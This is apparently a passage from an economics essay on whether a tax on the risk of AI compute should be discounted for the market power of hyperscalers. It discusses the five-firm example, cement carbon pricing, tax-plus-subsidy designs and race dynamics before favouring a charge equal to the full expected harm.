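| 5 | $0.67 | $1.33 |
| 10 | $1.33 | $1.67 |
| 20 | $1.67 | $1.83 |

Charging the full $2 tax can be worse than charging no tax. In the five-firm example, if the elasticity is 1.5 at every price, output is 19% too low with the full tax and 13% too high with no tax. The full tax causes nearly three times as large a loss to society as no tax does.

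The five hyperscalers differ in size, and by a standard measure they are as concentrated as about four equal firms, which would lower the best tax to about 33 cents. If the market includes every owner of AI chips, it is as concentrated as one with about eight equal firms, and the best tax is about $1.17. A regulator would have to decide which firms compete with each other before using the formula.

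Cement is a real case of market power and leakage occurring together. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) studied carbon pricing in the American cement industry. According to *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, the industry is highly concentrated and imports have at times exceeded 20% of the domestic market. The paper found that making producers pay for the full harm of their emissions left society worse off, while policies designed to limit both market power and leakage could leave it better off.

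The simple formula also assumes that firms can reduce harm only by producing less. AI developers can reduce it by taking more care too, but a low tax gives them little reason to do so. If the tax is a third of each developer's expected harm, a developer that cuts that harm from $2 to $1 per unit saves only about 33 cents per unit in tax.

A government could solve this by taxing harm at the full $2 and subsidising each unit of compute by $1.33. A developer would still pay a net 67 cents at first, but would now save a full dollar by halving the harm. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Environmental Policies within Cournot Oligopoly*, that combining taxes and subsidies gives the best result in a model of this kind. Subsidising some of the world's richest companies would be politically difficult.

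Other assumptions can reverse the result. Requate (2005), in *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition*, surveys models with one firm, a few firms, different products and free entry. In some models of this type, the best tax is higher than the harm. This can happen when too many firms enter a market and duplicate each other's fixed costs, or when a tax shifts production to a firm with much lower costs.

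### Why this may not fit AI

Applied directly to compute, the formula would turn the risk tax into a subsidy. The earlier example of $25 million in expected harm from a Grok 4-sized run comes to about 11 cents per H100-hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and there are five equal sellers with an elasticity of 1.5, the market-power correction is 27 cents. The best policy would then be to pay the companies 16 cents per H100-hour. This result depends heavily on whether the companies really hold back output.

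So far, the hyperscalers appear to be expanding the supply of compute quickly rather than holding it back to keep compute scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and already consumed most of their operating profits.

The cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% over part of 2026. This could look like market power, but a shortage would also raise prices, even if every company were building as fast as it could. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

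Companies further up the supply chain could still have market power. If Nvidia or TSMC limited output to keep prices high, the world would have too little compute for reasons unrelated to the hyperscalers, and Buchanan's argument would apply to chipmaking. A government could address that problem through competition policy without changing the risk tax.

A race between developers could justify a higher tax. Part of what a company gains by training a model first is taken from its rivals, so it adds nothing to society's total benefit. Suppose an extra unit of compute gives a developer an advantage worth $1.33 and costs its rivals the same amount. The race then adds $1.33 of excess incentive to expand, which exactly cancels the correction for market power in the five-firm example, so the best tax returns to the full $2. If the race also makes rivals cut back on safety testing, the tax should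 be higher still.

A charge equal to the full expected harm is therefore a better starting point for now than a discounted one. That could change if the shortage ends and the largest companies stop expanding. A regulator could watch for idle chips, or finished sites that stay closed, while rental prices remain well above costs.
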